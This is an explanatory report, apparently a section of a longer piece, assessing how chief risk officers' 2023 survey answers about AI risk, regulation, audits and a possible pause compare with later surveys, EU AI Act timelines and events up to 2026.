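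But someone can want a law soon and still find it burdensome. In 2023, at least eight respondents both supported faster AI rules and listed regulation as a severe risk. The word "short-term" also leaves open the view that the Act would prove worthwhile later. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) drew on interviews with 15 people about the Act and a workshop with 15 stakeholders in autumn 2025. It found broad support for the Act's objectives, alongside concerns about how it would work in practice.

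The second explanation is more plausible because it doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind. Support for faster rules may still have fallen between the surveys, which the Forum could have checked by repeating its 2023 question.

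## 2025 and 2026: no third survey, and how the answers of 2023 have aged

### What the community published instead

The risk officers kept meeting after the surveys stopped. In November 2025, a month after one of these meetings, Atkinson, who works on the Forum's global risks team, published reflections from five of the officers. They worked for the insurer Sompo, the drug maker Novartis, the mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto, and the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries.

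Two of the five spoke about AI by name, both favourably. Scott Lester of BHP said he was encouraged by the "pragmatic optimism around AI" at the meeting, where people saw it as a generational shift rather than hype, especially because it came with a call for new skills. Alex Markovski of Rio Tinto said AI could "unlock value", as could partnerships between companies and governments and care for the environment. Barbara Badoino of Novartis spoke only of technology in general, which she said improves foresight while human judgement builds trust. Nobody mentioned AI regulation, a pause, or checks on algorithms.

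The two favourable remarks in Atkinson's article are weak evidence that chief risk officers have become less worried about AI since 2023, when their worry was unanimous. Everyone who took part in the 2023 survey responded to the same statements, and the answers were counted, whereas the article only quotes five people. One aim of the article was to report what made the members optimistic about the year ahead. The five also spoke under their own names and their employers' names, which gives an executive good reason to sound confident, while the 2023 respondents were anonymous. Two favourable remarks are compatible with anywhere from 3% to 100% of the 77 members listed in January 2026 being optimistic about AI.

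The remarks don't contradict the earlier answers either, because a risk officer can believe both that AI will be very valuable and that companies and governments are managing its risks too slowly. The 2023 survey had no statement about AI's benefits, so the remarks can't be compared with an earlier level of optimism.

By October 2026 the community's web page also listed a publication called *Risk Management, Reimagined: Outlook to 2035*. The World Economic Forum describes it there in one sentence, as identifying four shifts "likely to define the next generation of risk management". The description doesn't name the shifts, and it mentions neither AI nor a survey. The title suggests a horizon of about ten years, while the Outlook looked ahead about half a year, so any percentages behind the new publication would probably reflect answers to a different question.

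The officers' views also went into the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). Between May and November 2025, the Forum gathered opinions from 161 people in interviews and workshops, including members of the community. The Forum says three members, from Infosys, Zurich and S&P Global, also sit on the report's advisory board. The report blends the officers' contributions with everyone else's, so outsiders can't tell which of its passages on AI came from the officers.

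### Where concern about AI went

Larger surveys listed AI as a separate risk. The most useful are the Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey, its Executive Opinion Survey of business leaders, and the Allianz Risk Barometer, the German insurer's yearly ranking of business risks.

| Survey | Who answered | What they judged | AI's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risks Perception Survey, August to September 2025 | 1,302 experts | The one risk most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026 | 8th of 33 |
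| The same | Up to 1,105 of them | Severity over the next two years | 30th of 33 |
| The same | Up to 1,105 of them | Severity over the next ten years | 5th of 33 |
| Executive Opinion Survey, March to June 2025 | Over 11,000 executives in 116 economies | The five biggest threats to their own country in the next two years | 1st in Germany and Kuwait, outside the top five for the G20 |
| Allianz Risk Barometer 2026 | 3,338 risk specialists | The most important business risks of the coming year | 2nd, up from 10th |

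The 30th and fifth places come from the same survey, in which respondents scored each risk from 1 to 7 for both periods and the Forum ranked the averages. The gap reflects the different periods and doesn't show a change in opinion, so the Forum's description of AI as the risk with "the largest rise in ranking over time" is misleading. The valid comparison is with the previous year's ten-year list, where AI came sixth, so it rose one place.

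AI came eighth for 2026 but 30th for a two-year period that includes most of 2026. The two questions count opinions differently. For 2026, each person named a single risk, and the votes were so scattered that 4%, or about 50 people, was enough to put AI eighth. The two-year ranking also includes the scores of everyone who thought AI a mild problem, so a risk that alarms only a small group will rank high on the first question and low on the second.

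The Forum attributes the 30th place to respondents seeing harm from AI as fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as war and misinformation, which came second. If respondents do count some of that harm under other risks, even a separate entry for AI doesn't capture all their concern about it.

The executives' answers varied more because they judged their own countries. Risk & Insurance's *Business Leaders Elevate Social and Technology Risks Alongside Economic Concerns* (2025) reported that AI came second in Saudi Arabia and Ghana, and fourth in the United States. To rank risks for a group such as the G20, the Forum averages the ranks from each country, so a first place in Germany may not show in the group's ranking. The national results are also less reliable than the total of 11,000 respondents suggests, since that is only about 95 per economy.

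Misinformation entered the G20's top five risks for the first time. *Global Risks for Business*, a report by Marsh, the insurance broker that worked with the Forum on the survey, links this to a year of rapid AI adoption, among other causes. That is plausible, but the executives only picked risks from a list and weren't asked why.

Of the three surveys, Allianz's is the closest to the Outlook's survey of risk officers, because it covers business risks in the near future. It also shows the largest change, with 32% of respondents naming AI. Allianz draws its respondents from its customers, insurance brokers and its own specialists, so like the Forum's community, they are not a random sample. Allianz also sells cover for many of the risks on the list. But the respondent pool and Allianz's commercial interest were much the same a year earlier, when AI came tenth, so they can't easily explain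 the rise.

For a fourth survey, the United Nations questioned 1,300 people in 155 countries for its 2026 risk report. It likewise reports that concern about AI and other frontier technologies, including the concentration of power, "rose sharply".

Business people had become markedly more concerned about AI by early 2026. Experts who were asked about the next decade already ranked AI high and moved it up only slightly. The Forum's risk officers may have followed either pattern or neither.

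### Which answers events can test

Three and a half years after the 2023 survey, there is evidence on some of its answers, but not all of them could turn out right or wrong. The statement that AI would have a material impact by the end of 2023 was a forecast with a deadline. The planned AI audits were intentions, which organisations could carry out or drop. The answers on reputational risk were assessments, and evidence can strengthen or weaken those without settling them. Faster regulation and a slowdown or pause were wishes that governments and companies could follow or ignore without proving them true or false.

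### Material impact by the end of 2023

The forecast is hard to check even though its deadline has passed. The respondents were anonymous, so nobody can look up what happened at their organisations, and the Forum left each respondent to decide what counted as "material".

AI was spreading at the time. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 30% of EU enterprises with at least 250 employees used some form of AI in 2023. In a McKinsey survey from early 2024, 65% of respondents said their organisations regularly used generative AI, nearly twice the share ten months earlier. McKinsey counted organisations that used the technology in just one business function, so the figure could include a company where only the marketing team used a chatbot, to draft advertisements, which is far from a material impact on the company's business model.

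Effects on profit took longer. In a McKinsey survey from July 2024, more than 80% of respondents said generative AI had had no tangible effect on their whole organisation's earnings. If the community's members had similar results, a forecast of material financial impact by December 2023 was wrong for most of them.

However, the statement covered all AI, and banks had used older kinds of machine learning to detect fraud and assess borrowers for years before ChatGPT. A bank's risk officer could have agreed with the statement and been right without any foresight, because AI already had a material impact when she answered.

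### The planned audits

The Forum published no follow-up on the AI audits that at least ten respondents' organisations had planned, so it isn't known how many took place, what they covered, or whether anyone withdrew an algorithm as a result.

The closest evidence is PwC's 2024 survey of US executives, in which 58% said their organisation had completed a preliminary assessment of its AI risks. Such an assessment might list where a company uses AI and what could go wrong in each place, whereas an audit in the Forum's sense would check the algorithms themselves. About two fifths of PwC's respondents had not reported even the easier step roughly a year after the Forum's survey. This suggests that an intention to audit is weak evidence that an audit took place. It doesn't show that the risk officers' plans were not carried out, because organisations that send someone to a Forum community may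 well be more careful than the average US company.

Many company boards still seem to lack the skills to deal with AI risks. Ruiz (2026) reports this gap in *Global Directors’ and Officers’ Survey Report 2026*, written for the insurance broker WTW, and says AI risks are rising quickly on board agendas. She attributes the growing concern to errors, fraud and weak governance. WTW has a commercial interest in the warning because it sells directors insurance against lawsuits.

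### Reputational risk

More than three quarters of respondents thought AI posed a risk to their organisation's reputation, and that assessment has aged well. Large US companies later expressed a similar view in their annual reports. The Conference Board found that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing at least one AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Reputational harm was the most common kind, disclosed by 38% of companies.

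The risk did not necessarily grow sixfold in two years. Shareholders may sue a company that leaves out a risk and later suffers from it, while adding a paragraph takes almost no effort. Once competitors include such a paragraph, lawyers will tend to recommend it. The count is better evidence that companies consider AI important enough to mention than of how much damage they expect.

There are also real cases, one of them at a firm with a member in the community. In July 2025 the Australian government published a review by Deloitte Australia of the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the review. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. In October Deloitte corrected the review, removing false references and an invented quotation from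 a court judgment, and disclosed that its staff had used a generative AI model from OpenAI. It agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the review's substance and recommendations had not changed.

The errors were mostly in the references, but clients pay a consultancy for work they can trust without checking every footnote. The refund was trivial for a firm of Deloitte's size, but press coverage around the world embarrassed it. It is not publicly known whether the firm lost any clients as a result.

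Deloitte was on the community's lists in both 2023 and 2026, but it may not have answered the survey, and its Australian business is a separate firm within a global network. The case shows that the danger was real for the kind of organisation that belongs to the community, but not that a respondent foresaw this particular trouble.

The officers' other assessment, that AI was outpacing the management of its risks, is harder to check. The Forum didn't specify how to measure the speed of either, and no later event could have proved a respondent wrong.

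### Faster regulation

Lawmakers have since acted, though they were already working on AI rules when 21 of 23 risk officers called for faster regulation in 2023. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators agreed on its content in December 2023, half a year after the survey, and it entered into force in August 2024.

Most of its duties came later, in stages:

- February 2025: bans on a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour
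- August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT
- August 2026, in the original timetable: most duties for "high-risk" systems

The third stage matters most to the risk officers' employers. The high-risk category includes AI that assesses whether a person should get a loan, sets the price of life or health insurance, or screens job applicants. Banks and insurers, which make up much of the community, do all three. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready.

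The original date was already more than three years after the risk officers gave their answers. The proposed dates would extend the gap to four and a half years for loans and job applications, and to five for products. On timing, the EU went against what the risk officers wanted in 2023, but it moved towards the view of some risk officers in 2024 that the Act was a short-term hindrance.

In October 2023, US President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

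The delays also change how to read the 55% who said in June 2023 that they understood how AI rules would affect their organisation. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the AI Act that month, and the negotiators then changed the text. Respondents who had the Act in mind could only have understood a draft, and some may have prepared for duties and dates that no longer hold.

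### A slowdown or pause

No general pause followed in the deployment or development of AI. The share of large EU enterprises using AI rose from about 30% in 2023 to 41% in 2024 and 55% in 2025, according to Eurostat. The six-month moratorium that the Future of Life Institute had called for in its open letter did not happen, and OpenAI released GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4, in August 2025.

The EU and Italy have imposed narrower halts. The EU's AI Act permanently bans certain uses of AI, and Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025 because of how it handled personal data. These measures covered a few practices and one product, whereas the survey's statement was about AI in general.

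The ten respondents who agreed with that statement did not get what they wanted, but the outcome doesn't prove them wrong or the 13 who disagreed right. Companies' decisions to go ahead show that they expected to gain from AI or feared falling behind competitors, but are little evidence of whether waiting would have been wiser. Settling that question would require comparing the harm a slower rollout would have prevented with the benefits it would have delayed, and the survey covered neither.
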